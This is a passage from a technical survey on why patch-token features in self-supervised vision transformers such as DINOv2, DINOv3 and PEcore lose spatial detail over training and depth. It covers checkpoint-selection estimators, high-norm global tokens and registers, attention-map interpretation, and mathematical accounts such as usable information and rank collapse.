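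Every ten epochs they froze the encoder and trained a linear head on its last-layer features for four segmentation benchmarks: COCO-Stuff, PASCAL VOC, ADE20K and Cityscapes (street scenes). In every combination of method and benchmark, an earlier checkpoint beat the last one. With up to 80 checkpoints to choose from, noise alone would produce a small gap, so its size matters more than its presence. The best checkpoint, chosen with labelled data, scored on average 3.6 mIoU points higher than the last one.

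The table compares the last checkpoint with an earlier one that Dai and colleagues picked using DSE, a label-free estimator described below. The final column gives the average gain across all four benchmarks.

| Method | Network | COCO-Stuff mIoU, last / chosen | VOC mIoU, last / chosen | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | ViT-S | 15.1 / 30.9 | 5.9 / 42.0 | 18.5 |
| BYOL | ResNet-50 | 30.7 / 37.1 | 45.4 / 51.1 | 6.8 |
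| EsViT | Swin-Tiny | 33.4 / 41.6 | 54.3 / 59.8 | 5.4 |
| I-JEPA | ViT-B | 34.0 / 39.6 | 52.6 / 59.3 | 4.8 |
| DINO | ViT-S | 36.0 / 40.1 | 45.8 / 56.3 | 4.5 |
| iBOT | ViT-S | 43.2 / 45.4 | 64.4 / 66.8 | 2.5 |
| MAE | ViT-S | 36.4 / 36.7 | 47.9 / 48.9 | 0.9 |
| SwAV | ResNet-50 | 40.8 / 41.0 | 55.6 / 56.0 | 0.3 |

The first six methods in the table account for about nine tenths of the total gain. Nine of the sixteen gained less than one point on average, which is close to what noise could produce. So the decline is widespread but large in only some methods.

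BYOL lost about seven points with a ResNet, which has no class token or attention, so global information entering patches through a class token cannot explain that decline. DINO and iBOT used the same network, but iBOT adds a patch-level loss to DINO's image-level one. On VOC, the chosen checkpoint beat the last one by 2.4 points for iBOT and 10.5 for DINO, but on ADE20K the gains were 3.4 and 3.5 points. A patch-level loss evidently does not prevent the decline.

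MoCo v3 has the largest effect on the averages. Its last checkpoint scored 5.9 on VOC segmentation, which is almost useless, yet it reached 60.7 on DAVIS tracking, close to the 61.5 of its best checkpoint. Tracking compares tokens directly, so the final tokens must still have differed from place to place, but the linear head could not use those differences to separate classes. MAE, which learns by reconstructing the pixels of hidden patches, showed the reverse pattern, barely changing on segmentation but falling from 49.2 to 41.2 on tracking. A single dense task is therefore not enough to tell whether an encoder has deteriorated.

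Dai and colleagues also measured depth error on NYUv2 with a linear layer for seven of the methods. In all seven, the error was higher at the last checkpoint than at the best. DINO's rose from 0.515 to 0.553, for example. They then fine-tuned the encoders of ten methods for segmentation instead of freezing them. The last checkpoint was still 2.9 points worse than the best on average, but only 1.1 points worse excluding MoCo v3. Fine-tuning can evidently make up for much of the decline.

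An encoder trained on ImageNet might become so specialised to those images that it gets worse on others. To test this, Dai and colleagues trained DINO on COCO and evaluated it on COCO as well. Its mIoU still fell by 4.0 points, from 36.3 at the best checkpoint to 32.3 at the last, and they conclude that overfitting is not the cause. The experiment rules out a mismatch between training and test data. It is weaker evidence against memorisation, since the encoder was trained on the same images many times, but memorisation is also unlikely in DINOv3 because its decline began early.

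### Estimating dense quality without labels

Testing every checkpoint on a labelled dataset is expensive, and developers may not know which tasks users will have. Dai and colleagues designed the Dense representation Structure Estimator (DSE) to predict segmentation performance from the features alone. It takes 2,048 training images and works in four steps:

1. It groups the patch tokens with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each token to the nearest of k cluster centres. The clusters stand in for classes, with three clusters for a single image and 24 for a group of eight.
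2. It measures the distance from each token to the nearest centre of another cluster and averages the results. This is M_inter.
3. It estimates the radius of each cluster and averages these too. This is M_intra. The radius is the sum of the cluster's singular values, which measure how far its tokens spread in each direction, divided by √(N − 1), where N is the number of tokens in the cluster.
4. It takes tokens from different images and computes their effective rank, M_dim, which is roughly the number of directions that the tokens really use.

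The score is then:

- DSE = M_inter − M_intra + λ · M_dim

The constant λ puts the two parts on the same scale, based on how much each varies across a run's checkpoints. A higher score should mean that classes are easier to separate.

The effective rank is exp(−Σ p log p), where each share p is a singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% of the total and three others have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2, even though the tokens still occupy four dimensions.

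Dai and colleagues measured how well DSE orders the checkpoints of a run with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The average over all methods and benchmarks was 0.57, so DSE put roughly 79% of checkpoint pairs in the right order. Separability alone (M_inter − M_intra) gave 0.39 and effective rank alone gave 0.24. RankMe, an existing estimator that uses the effective rank of whole-image features, gave −0.08, which fits the finding that image-level and dense quality can diverge.

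τ varied widely around the average. It was about 0.9 for SwAV, whose performance hardly changed, and close to zero for DINO on COCO-Stuff and VOC.

### The error bound behind DSE

DSE comes from a theorem about a simple classifier that assigns each token to the class with the nearest centre. This is a special case of a linear classifier, so the best possible linear classifier makes no more errors. The theorem assumes that the tokens of each class are independent draws from one distribution and that very distant tokens are rare (in technical terms, the distribution is sub-Gaussian). For any small δ, the error rate is then at most:

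- δ + P(D − r < C)

D is the distance from a token to the nearest wrong class centre, r is the estimated radius of the token's own class, and C is a safety margin that grows as δ shrinks. The classifier is reliable if D exceeds r by some margin for nearly every token.

The error prediction uses a radius for the whole class instead of each token's own distance from its centre. K-means assigns every token to the cluster with the nearest centre, so comparing individual distances would always predict an error of zero.

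The independence assumption is doubtful, because neighbouring patches usually show the same object. The bound is also very loose. The ordinary radius of a cluster uses the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, but DSE uses their sum. For ViT-S tokens, which have 384 entries, the sum is about 20 times larger if the tokens spread equally in all directions. For one DINO checkpoint, M_inter − M_intra was −1.22, so the estimated radius was larger than the typical distance to another cluster. If real classes resemble those clusters, the theorem then allows an error rate close to 100%, far above the linear head's actual error.

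A second result gives only intuitive support for the effective-rank term. If the class centres are far enough apart, the bound on the error falls exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. But the proof uses the total number of dimensions in the token vector, which is fixed during a run, and the distance it requires between centres grows with that number. The theorem does not cover effective rank.

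DSE can still be useful, since an estimator can follow performance without giving a tight bound. The evidence for DSE is mostly its correlation with measured mIoU.

### Choosing checkpoints and adding DSE to the loss

To choose a checkpoint, Dai and colleagues look for local peaks in DSE over the run and keep the three highest. Across the sixteen methods and four benchmarks, the checkpoints chosen this way scored 3.0 mIoU points higher on average than the last checkpoints. MoCo v3 accounts for more than a third of that gain, and without it the average is 2.0 points. Choosing with labels gained 3.6 points but took 2.43 GPU hours, compared with 0.025 for DSE. Choosing by training loss was 1.0 point worse than taking the last checkpoint.

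DSE can find a good checkpoint even when it ranks checkpoints badly. On VOC it had almost no correlation with DINO's performance, yet the checkpoint it picked scored 10.5 points higher than the last one. A user still has to choose among up to three candidates.

The researchers also used DSE as a regulariser, subtracting 0.001 times the DSE score from the original training loss and training for ten more epochs from the best checkpoint. On VOC, DINO reached 57.8 mIoU with the regulariser and 56.6 without it, and MoCo v3 reached 52.1 with it and 49.1 without it.

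The two parts of DSE affected DINO and MoCo v3 differently. DINO gained 0.8 points from the separability term alone and 0.3 from the rank term alone. For MoCo v3, the rank term alone gave the whole gain, and training with only the separability term collapsed. This matches the curves Dai and colleagues had seen, in which MoCo v3's features shrank into fewer dimensions and DINO's clusters became harder to separate. The rise in score after they changed the loss is better evidence about causes than the correlations are. However, ten epochs are too few to show whether the gain would last over hundreds more with the regulariser.

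### Earlier checkpoints and earlier layers

All these curves are for the output layer, where the pretraining loss acts most directly. An earlier checkpoint has had less training on that loss, and an earlier layer is further from it, so either can have better patch tokens than the final output. This fits Bolya and colleagues' observation that the last layers turn general features into ones suited to the pretraining objective. Longer training could take that conversion further.

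An earlier checkpoint usually has a worse class token, and users can only choose one if the developer released it. An earlier layer is available in any open model, and users can take patch tokens from it while still taking the class token from the last layer.

The DINOv3 layer sweep does not show whether the two effects are the same. In the finished 7B model, depth estimation, tracking and matching points between views of an object peaked around layer 32 of 40, where results were only slightly better than at the last layer, while ADE20K segmentation improved smoothly with layer depth. But that model had already gone through Gram anchoring, a repair stage that restores the similarities between patches, so the sweep does not show what its layers looked like when the output was at its worst.

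A direct test would be to score every layer of every checkpoint. If only the last layers deteriorate, a middle layer of the final checkpoint should do about as well as the best early checkpoint. If the whole network changes, no layer of the final checkpoint will match it. Researchers have probed a small DINO encoder across both layers and epochs. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) also follows features across both, but only in supervised training, and it does not establish whether patch tokens and the class token develop differently.

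Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, suggest a possible link between depth and the rising similarity in DINOv3. They measured the cosine similarity between the class token and the patches before and after each operation in a fully trained DINOv2 ViT-L, averaging over 1,000 images and all blocks. Self-attention raised the similarity markedly, and the normalisation step before attention brought it back to nearly zero. Normalisation applies the same weights to both kinds of token, but it can separate them because some vector entries are large only in patch tokens and others only in the class token. This division becomes sharper with depth.

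Attention therefore makes the class token and the patches more similar in each block, and normalisation separates them again before the next one. The network's output comes after the last attention step. If training gradually strengthened the effect of attention or weakened that of normalisation, the class token and the patches would become more similar at the output. Marouani and colleagues measured finished models, so this explanation of the DINOv3 curves remains a hypothesis.

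### Two explanations for the same decline

Many things change at once as training continues, so curves that move together cannot show which change causes which. For example, in *CODI*, a second study from the group behind DSE, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a DINOv2 ViT-S for a million iterations on ImageNet-1k. Between iteration 625,000 and the end, VOC mIoU fell from 69.4 to 68.3, while the accuracy of k-NN classification on ImageNet, which labels an image according to its most similar training images, rose from 75.9% to 76.9%.

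The share of the class token's attention that went to patches, rather than to registers and the class token itself, fell late in training, along with dense performance. The class token's attention to patches concentrated on a few distinctive ones, such as an animal's eyes or mouth. Segmentation errors were most common on the patches it attended to least, such as the wheels of a bus.

Siméoni and colleagues conclude from their curves that patch tokens become too similar to the class token, while Dai and colleagues conclude that many patches receive too little of the class token's semantic information. These explanations suggest almost opposite remedies. Gram anchoring keeps the similarities between patches close to what they were earlier in training, while CODI adds a small part of the class token's target to the target for each hidden patch. Both methods raised segmentation scores. They may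 be correcting different problems, since one model has 7 billion parameters and the other about 20 million, and their similarity and attention curves measure different things.

In the DINOv3 project, Siméoni and colleagues also trained smaller encoders, with up to 0.8 billion parameters, for a million iterations to imitate the finished 7B model, using the same first-phase losses. They saw no loss of consistency between patches and did not need Gram anchoring. The teacher was fixed in these runs, whereas in ordinary DINO training it is a running average of the student. A changing teacher could pass on a small loss of local detail to the student, and the next average would carry that loss back into the teacher. The comparison does not isolate this effect, because the fixed teacher had already gone through the repair stage and the students were smaller than the 7B model. But it does show that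 a million iterations on these losses do not always damage the patch tokens.

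## What the feature and attention maps show

Patch tokens from late layers, or from late in pretraining, can score poorly on segmentation and detection. To find out what has changed in the tokens, researchers map the encoder's internal features and attention, with one value or colour per patch. These maps led to the discovery of global tokens, but they can also make features look better or worse than they are.

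### Norms, similarities, attention and colours

A norm map shows the length of each patch's vector, usually at the output of the last layer, before the final normalisation evens out the lengths. A similarity map, such as those Siméoni and colleagues drew for DINOv3, compares one chosen patch's vector with all the others and ignores length. If the chosen patch lies on a dog, a good map is bright on the rest of the dog and dark on the lawn around it.

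An attention map shows the weights that one token gives to all the others in a layer, normally averaged over the attention heads. Most published maps use the class token in the last layer, but any patch token has one too. Stacking the maps of all patches gives the full attention matrix, with a row for each attending token and a column for each token it attends to. If every token attends to the same patch, the matrix has a bright vertical line.

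These readings can differ because attention depends on queries and keys, which the layer computes from normalised tokens. A token's length may therefore not indicate how much attention it attracts.

The coloured pictures in many papers come from principal component analysis (PCA), which reduces each token to three numbers:

1. Collect the patch tokens and subtract their average.
2. Find the three perpendicular directions along which the tokens vary most.
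3. Record where each token lies along these directions.
4. Use the three numbers as the red, green and blue values of the patch.

Patches with similar colours are therefore similar along three directions out of a thousand or more. A few very long tokens can dominate those directions. If 24 of 1,024 tokens are ten times as long as the rest, each contributes a hundred times as much squared length as an ordinary token. Together they contribute more than twice as much as the other 1,000 tokens, so much of the colour range goes to separating them from the rest.

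Bolya and colleagues had this problem with PEcore G. Before applying PCA, they averaged the feature map with a slightly blurred copy of itself, which weakens isolated tokens and keeps what neighbouring patches share. The blurred features looked more detailed. In one picture, tiles became visible in a background that had looked muddled. So a noisy PCA picture is weak evidence that detail is missing, and pictures processed differently are hard to compare.

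### Long vectors in plain backgrounds

The study of global tokens began when LOST, which finds objects without labels by comparing patch features, performed poorly with DINOv2. LOST located an object in 61.9% of the VOC 2007 images with the original DINO encoder but only 35.3% with DINOv2, even though DINOv2 is better at segmentation and depth estimation. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traced the failure to a few patch tokens with very long vectors.

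In the 40-layer DINOv2-g, most output tokens had a norm between 0 and 100, but 2.37% exceeded 150, a cutoff chosen by hand from a distribution with two peaks. These high-norm tokens began to separate from the others around layer 15. They appeared only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

Darcet and colleagues then tested what these tokens contain:

- **Redundancy.** They compared each patch with its four neighbours just after the patch projection, before any attention. Patches that later became outliers closely resembled their neighbours, as patches of sky or wall do.
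- **Position.** A linear probe recovered the exact position of 41.7% of ordinary tokens but only 22.8% of outliers. The average error was 0.79 patches for ordinary tokens and 5.09 for outliers.
- **Pixels.** A linear probe that reconstructed the patch had an error of 18.4 on ordinary tokens and 25.2 on outliers.
- **Image class.** A classifier that received a single randomly chosen token identified aircraft models with 17.1% accuracy from an ordinary token and 79.1% from an outlier. The class token gave 87.3%.

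The aircraft result is the most striking because a patch of empty sky contains no information about the model of a plane, so that information must have come from elsewhere in the image. The gap was much smaller on ImageNet, at 65.8% against 69.0%.

Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, sufficiently trained encoders reuse the tokens of redundant patches to store image-wide information, and discard the local content. The evidence that these tokens store image-wide information is stronger than the evidence that they discard local content. A single probe fitted to all tokens is trained on about 98% ordinary tokens, so it may do badly on outliers partly because their scale and direction differ from those of most training examples.

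The outliers also make up a small share of the image. Darcet and colleagues compared ordinary patches from a model without registers and a model with four. The position probe scored 66.3% without registers and 65.8% with them, and the pixel errors were 15.9 and 16.0. Registers removed the outliers but left the local information in the other patches almost unchanged. Outliers can therefore explain lost detail in the patches they occupy, but not a decline across most of the image. DINOv3's segmentation scores, for example, fell during training even though the model had registers and no high-norm patch tokens.

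### Which claims held in other encoders

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated these tests on more models, including OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP; DeiT3, a transformer trained on class labels; and Swin and PVT, two hierarchical designs that merge patches into a coarser grid in deeper layers. They defined outliers as the longest 2% of tokens in each model instead of using a fixed cutoff.

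| Encoder | Position accuracy, ordinary / long tokens (%) | Pixel error, ordinary / long (lower is better) | ImageNet accuracy from one token, ordinary / long (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 45.5 / 7.6 | 337 / 926 | 50.0 / 68.3 |
| DINOv2-S | 28.1 / 19.2 | 383 / 522 | 55.6 / 57.0 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8 / 8.2 | 573 / 984 | 59.2 / 69.5 |
| DeiT3-M | 7.5 / 7.1 | 801 / 1,506 | 69.2 / 79.0 |
| Swin-S | 19.4 / 13.4 | 3,945 / 3,687 | 74.1 / 76.2 |
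| PVT-b2 | 37.8 / 100.0 | 3,826 / 5,132 | 69.3 / 63.5 |

DINOv2-G fit the original account well. Its high-norm tokens held poor local information but good global information, and they appeared in redundant patches. In OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M, high-norm tokens also appeared in redundant patches and did better than other tokens in classification. DINOv2-S has no separate group of high-norm tokens, so its "outliers" are the ordinary tokens with the highest norms, and they differ little from the rest in classification.

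The claim that long tokens lose position information holds less widely. Baxevanakis and colleagues count OpenCLIP-B as support, but the probe found the exact position of its long tokens slightly more often than that of its ordinary ones. The long tokens did worse only on average distance, with an error of 6.4 patches against 3.9 for ordinary tokens. In OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M, the probe placed only about 7% of ordinary tokens correctly on a grid of 196 positions, while in DINOv2-G it placed 45% correctly on a grid of 1,369. An encoder trained without a patch loss can thus have little readable position information in any of its final tokens, long or ordinary.

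Model size was a poor predictor of long tokens. Large models had them, but OpenCLIP-B had at least as many as the much bigger OpenCLIP-H. Darcet and colleagues had already seen them in base-sized OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models.

The account failed for the hierarchical encoders. In PVT-b2, the long tokens gave worse classification but perfect position prediction. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute this to PVT's convolutions, which preserve spatial order. The cause may be simpler. PVT's final grid has 49 tokens, so the longest 2% are about one token per image. If that token is always in the same place, a probe can learn its position without using the token's features.

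Baxevanakis and colleagues also object to treating outliers in norm maps and bright spots in attention maps as the same thing. The two coincide in DINOv2-G, but DINOv2-L has bright spots in its attention map and a much cleaner norm map. This may be partly because the maps are measured at different points. The last layer computes its attention from the tokens that enter it, while the norm map uses the tokens that leave it. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) found in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* that norms in DINOv2-L drop sharply in the final block. One block earlier, the background patches that attracted the most attention had an average norm of 523, compared with about 55 for the rest.

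Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) offer a more direct challenge in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*. They trained sparse autoencoders, which break each token down into a small number of active features, on tokens from layer 8 of DINOv2-small. A vision-language model then described the patches that activated each feature most. The features from long tokens mostly corresponded to texture and background, and those from registers to objects and other high-level concepts. Varma and colleagues call the long tokens a "texture sink".

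This need not contradict the global-information account, because DINOv2-small is one of the models in which Darcet and colleagues found no outliers. Its highest-norm 2.37% of tokens are therefore ordinary patches, and ordinary background patches should encode texture. Varma and colleagues switched off the five strongest register features, which lowered the similarity between the original and altered representations by 48%. Switching off the five weakest lowered it by 47%, so the size of the drop does not depend on what the features represent.

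### The change at layer 33

In PEcore G, tracking performs best at layer 32, just before global tokens appear, and detection performs best around layer 40. To see what changes in between, Bolya and colleagues drew three maps for each of layers 30 to 34: one patch's similarity to all others, that patch's attention, and the full attention matrix. Attention stayed local up to layer 32. At layer 33, vertical lines appeared in the matrix because every token began to attend to the same few background patches.

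They interpret layers 33 to 50 as a decoder that turns general features into the single image vector used in the contrastive loss. On this interpretation, the encoder proper ends at layer 32, and the useful features are still in the network, well before the output.

This hurts tracking because attention adds a similar vector to all tokens that attend to the same few patches, which makes it harder to tell objects apart by similarity alone. For example, two perpendicular unit vectors have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding to each the same third unit vector, perpendicular to both, raises their similarity to 0.5.

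Bolya and colleagues do not consider global tokens harmful in themselves, because most tasks perform best at a layer that already has them. A trained head, such as a detection head, can learn to ignore a direction that all tokens share, and the layers after layer 33 still add information about what an object is.

The appearance of global tokens does not explain the fall in detection, which starts about seven layers later. To explain the fall, the decoder reading must also assume that the last ten or so layers become too specialised. Smaller models give this reading some support. When Bolya and colleagues added attention pooling to a 24-layer model, the best layer for detection moved deeper, as expected if the pooling block took over part of the decoder's work. But the best layer in the final version of that model was still six layers from the end. This evidence is indirect, and the maps are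 only observations of a finished network.

### Background tokens and the class token

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeCLIP*, saw a similar change in CLIP, whose base-sized version has 12 layers. At layer 6, the class token spread its attention widely over the image. After layer 9, its attention shifted from the main objects to a few bright spots in the background, which the researchers call "proxy" tokens. Patch tokens also attended to these spots regardless of their own position, whether on a bird or on the branch it sat on.

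Proxy tokens appear to collect information from the rest of the image, which the class token then picks up. Patches that attend to a proxy gather less from other patches of the same object, so their features become less consistent across the object. Wang and colleagues used this diagnosis to design a fine-tuning method in which a second encoder supplies the missing correlations between patches.

They found no proxy tokens in the DINO and SAM families, but that contrast depends on which model is examined and how its maps are interpreted. Darcet and colleagues found outliers in the attention maps of large DINOv2 models. Bolya and colleagues found a grid-like pattern of dark spots in SAM 2.1-L's similarity maps, which they interpreted as global tokens.

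Ma and colleagues followed the order of events through DINOv2-L on 100 images from VOC 2007. They used object masks to separate foreground from background, and picked out the background patches that received more attention from the class token in the last layer than any foreground patch did. They call these rogue tokens. Three changes occurred in sequence:

- Around layers 13 to 15, rogue tokens paid unusually strong attention to the class token, reaching a weight of 0.40 at layer 15.
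- Around layer 17, their norms rose sharply.
- Around layers 18 to 20, the class token began to concentrate its attention on them.

Large norms therefore come late in the process. The order alone does not prove that reading the class token causes the rest, particularly because the researchers chose the rogue group by its final symptom. However, limiting the class-token readout also lowered the norms. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identifies a later step and traces the large-norm vectors to the activations of particular neurons.

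Class-token readout cannot be the only cause of global tokens, because PEcore G develops them at layer 33 without having a class token. It forms its image vector by attention pooling after the last layer.

### When the class token's map misses most of the signal

Many researchers use the class token's last-layer attention map to show which parts of the image produced the encoder's summary. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested whether that is justified in DINOv2 models with registers. The attention output of the class token is a sum of two parts:

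- output = Σ (a · v over patches) + Σ (a · v over registers)

Here a is an attention weight and v the value vector of the token it applies to. The map shows only the weights in the patch part. Lappe and Giese recomputed the output using patches alone and then registers alone, and compared each version with the full output by centred kernel alignment (CKA):

- CKA(X, Y) = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) / √(tr(XXᵀXXᵀ) · tr(YYᵀYYᵀ))

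Each row of X and Y is one image's vector minus the average vector, so XXᵀ is a table of similarities between images. CKA is 1 when two versions arrange the images in the same way.

In the small and base models, the patch part matched the full output almost perfectly. The match weakened as the models got larger, and in the giant model the register part matched better. For one image, the giant model produced a clean attention map, but the cosine similarity between the patch part and the full output was −0.009, so the highlighted patches contributed almost nothing to the direction of the output. Other images showed smaller discrepancies.

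Models without registers have a similar problem, because the residual connection carries the class token forward from the previous layer. In the giant model, this earlier state dominated the output, and the last layer made only small corrections.

Lappe and Giese call this a decoupling of local and global features. The decoupling limits what attention maps can show, but it is not evidence that patch tokens have lost detail. An encoder could keep its image summary in registers and still have excellent patch tokens.

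They also found that cosine similarity can hide image-specific information. The register with the largest norm in the giant model had an average similarity of 0.9989 across different images because a few very large entries, like those in DINOv3, dominated the measure. The normalisation before attention shrinks them, so the next layer can use the image-specific information in the other entries.

### Clean pictures and segmentation scores

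Features can fail to line up with objects even when the norm map is clean. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, found the patch most similar to the class token and checked whether it lay inside the object's bounding box. For a vision transformer trained on labels, the patch was inside the box in 42.7% of images without registers and 41.5% with them. For OpenCLIP, the figures were 39.8% and 37.6%. The original DINO, which has no high-norm tokens, scored only 45.3%, against 68.4% for a supervised ResNet. Shi and colleagues conclude that high norms are a symptom of a wider problem, in which background patches come to represent the whole image.

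The choice of vector also affects how clean a map looks. Darcet and colleagues drew LOST's maps from the keys, queries and values of an OpenCLIP model without registers. Outliers appeared as background spots in the key and query maps but not in the value maps.

Feature maps can look sharp even when the features are poor for segmentation. When Bolya and colleagues fine-tuned PEcore G to copy the patch similarities in SAM's mask predictions, the last-layer features became locally clear, but similar objects, such as two cats, received dissimilar features. Tracking improved, but performance on every other task they tested got worse.

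In *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction*, Su (2026) showed the same mismatch across the layers of one network, a small DINO model trained for 200 epochs on ImageNet-1k. Su applied the bounding-box test of Shi and colleagues to each layer throughout training and also trained a segmentation probe on each layer. Shallow layers did better than deeper ones on the bounding-box test but much worse on VOC segmentation. Their tokens stay close to the object's outline, but the object's class is not yet easy to predict from them.

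Su then attached the class token to every patch token before training the probe. This improved segmentation throughout and removed most of the decline in the final layers. If the decline had occurred only because the patches held too much global information, adding more should not have helped. At least in a model of this size, the result fits better with *CODI*'s explanation that many patches receive too little of the class token's semantic information.

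## Mathematical accounts of the loss

Layer sweeps, training curves and feature maps show where patch tokens get worse, but not whether a deep transformer has to lose detail. Several mathematical results address that question. The most general comes from information theory and applies regardless of what the layers compute.

### What a later layer cannot add

Every layer computes its tokens from the tokens of the layer before it and from nothing else. The data-processing inequality applies to any such chain. Let Y be some property of the image, such as the depth at each pixel, and let Z_k be the full set of tokens after layer k. Then:

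- I(Y; Z_k+1) ≤ I(Y; Z_k)

I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the tokens reduces uncertainty about Y. A perfect decoder would therefore never do better on a later layer than on an earlier one.

The inequality applies to all the tokens together. A single token can gain information from other tokens through attention, so the token for a patch of empty sky in DINOv2 could come to hold information that identifies a model of aircraft. The patch tokens as a group can also regain information from the class token or the registers.

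The inequality allows a layer to preserve all the information it receives, and the two sides are equal if the layer's computation is reversible. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that transformer language models turn different texts into different internal representations, both before and after training. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two texts with the same representation, and their algorithm recovers the exact input text from the hidden activations. The proof covers text, not images, and it guarantees only that two representations differ, not that they differ enough for a segmentation head to tell them apart.

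The inequality alone is hard to reconcile with the layer sweeps, in which Sanghavi's boundary probe improved up to the middle layers and PEcore G segmented best from a late layer. Those layers cannot have added information about the image, so the probes must measure something other than the amount of information present.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply the missing quantity. They start from a set V of predictors that a reader may use, for example all linear ones, and define:

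- H_V(Y) = the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can reach without seeing the tokens Z
- H_V(Y | Z) = the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can reach when it sees Z
- I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

The difference I_V is called usable information, or V-information. If V contains every possible predictor, I_V equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, I_V equals the variance that a linear regression explains.

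Suppose a token has two entries, a and b, each +1 or −1 at random, and a patch lies on a boundary exactly when a·b = 1. The token determines whether the patch lies on a boundary, so the mutual information is one bit. The usable information for a linear probe is zero, because neither entry alone predicts the product. If the next layer's feed-forward step computes a·b and stores it in a third entry, the mutual information is still one bit, but the usable information for a linear probe rises to one bit. Xu and colleagues make the same point with encryption. An encrypted message contains the same information as its plain text, but a reader who cannot decrypt the message can use only the plain text.

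The data-processing inequality does not hold for the information a limited decoder can use, so this usable information can rise or fall with depth. The gap between the best layer and the last layer is a loss of usable information for a particular head, and it may or may not involve a loss of mutual information.

Enlarging V cannot raise the loss of the best predictor in the set, but training may not find that predictor. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of estimating usable information from a finite sample, and the bound grows with the complexity of V. This is consistent with Sanghavi's larger depth probe, which probably overfit.

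Image generation provides a test with much larger decoders, because some generators work on a frozen encoder's tokens and must turn them back into pixels. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) trained such decoders on the last layer of DINOv2-B. Their reconstructions matched or beat those of SD-VAE, a network built for compressing images, on rFID, which compares the statistics of the reconstructed images with those of the originals (lower is better). The score improved from 0.58 with a base-sized decoder to 0.49 with an extra-large one.

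A decoder can get a good rFID by inventing plausible detail, however. *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared reconstructions pixel by pixel. The same kind of decoder, with 415 million parameters, reached 18.09 dB from the last layer of DINOv2-B, and in one picture it turned a gray Christmas hat red. A decoder with 89 million parameters reached 30.25 dB from the eighth of DINOv3-L's 24 layers, even after each token was compressed from 1,024 numbers to 128. A 10 dB difference is a tenfold difference in squared error, so the second decoder's squared error was roughly 16 times lower.

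The two encoders differ, so depth is not the only possible cause. In *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) kept the encoder fixed and summed the tokens of its last K layers, which leaves the decoder's input size unchanged. Reconstruction was much better than with the last layer alone. Earlier layers therefore supply detail that a large decoder could not get from the final tokens. It is still unknown whether an even larger decoder could recover this detail, but for practical heads it is effectively lost.

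### Repeated averaging

The data-processing inequality holds for any network. Other results concern attention specifically. Attention takes weighted averages, and repeated averaging tends to make things alike.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, analysed a network that consists only of attention layers, with no residual connections and no feed-forward steps. Let r measure how far the tokens are from all being identical. In each layer:

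- r′ ≤ c · r³, with c = 4βH/√d

H is the number of attention heads, d the length of the query and key vectors, and β a limit on the size of the weights. The bound is cubic in r because of two effects. Attention weights depend on products of tokens, so when the tokens are nearly alike, the weights for different tokens differ only by order r². These weights then average tokens that differ by only r, which gives the third factor of r. With c = 1 and r = 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than a hundred-millionth after three. The tokens converge to a single vector, which researchers call rank collapse because a matrix with identical rows has rank one.

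The bound shrinks only if c·r² is below 1, which requires small weights or tokens that are already similar. Dong and colleagues saw collapse well outside that range. When they removed the residual connections from three trained language models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, the tokens converged within a few layers. The feed-forward steps did not prevent this, although their inputs were unlike any from training.

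The residual connections in real encoders change this conclusion. Dong and colleagues expand the network into a sum over all the paths a token can take, where each layer either applies one of its heads or passes the token on unchanged. One path skips every layer and so preserves the original token. They show that infinitely many choices of weights keep the tokens as different as they were at the start, at any depth. One such choice sets all the value weights to zero, so the result shows that collapse is avoidable but not that trained networks avoid it. Feed-forward steps have a weaker effect. They multiply c by the largest factor by which the step can stretch a difference between tokens, which can slow the convergence.

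Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, gives a stronger result. For almost every set of tokens whose rank is below the maximum, adding the attention output to the tokens raises the rank, even without a feed-forward step. Layer normalisation leaves the rank unchanged under mild conditions. The theorem rules out perfect collapse, but it still allows the near-uniformity that would damage dense prediction. Tokens that share 99.9% of their content and differ slightly in many directions have full rank, yet a tracker would struggle to tell them apart.

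According to *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025), the strength of the residual connection and the scale of the initial weights together determine whether an untrained transformer collapses. In *Force without transmission* (2026), weakening the residual connection also caused a collapse in trained networks of 9 to 11 million parameters. With the connection intact, neither a ramp in weight decay nor larger initial weights caused a collapse, and a burst of high learning rate only lowered the rank. Those networks are much smaller than PEcore G, but the result makes a classic rank collapse an unlikely explanation for the loss of spatial detail in encoders with ordinary residual connections.

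### Attention as a low-pass filter

Averaging neighbouring patches also acts as a low-pass filter, which removes rapid (high-frequency) variation across the grid and largely keeps slow (low-frequency) variation. If a feature's value alternates between +1 and −1 from one patch to the next, averaging neighbours gives zero, but if it rises slowly across the image, averaging barely changes it. Thin structures and sharp boundaries depend on the high frequencies.

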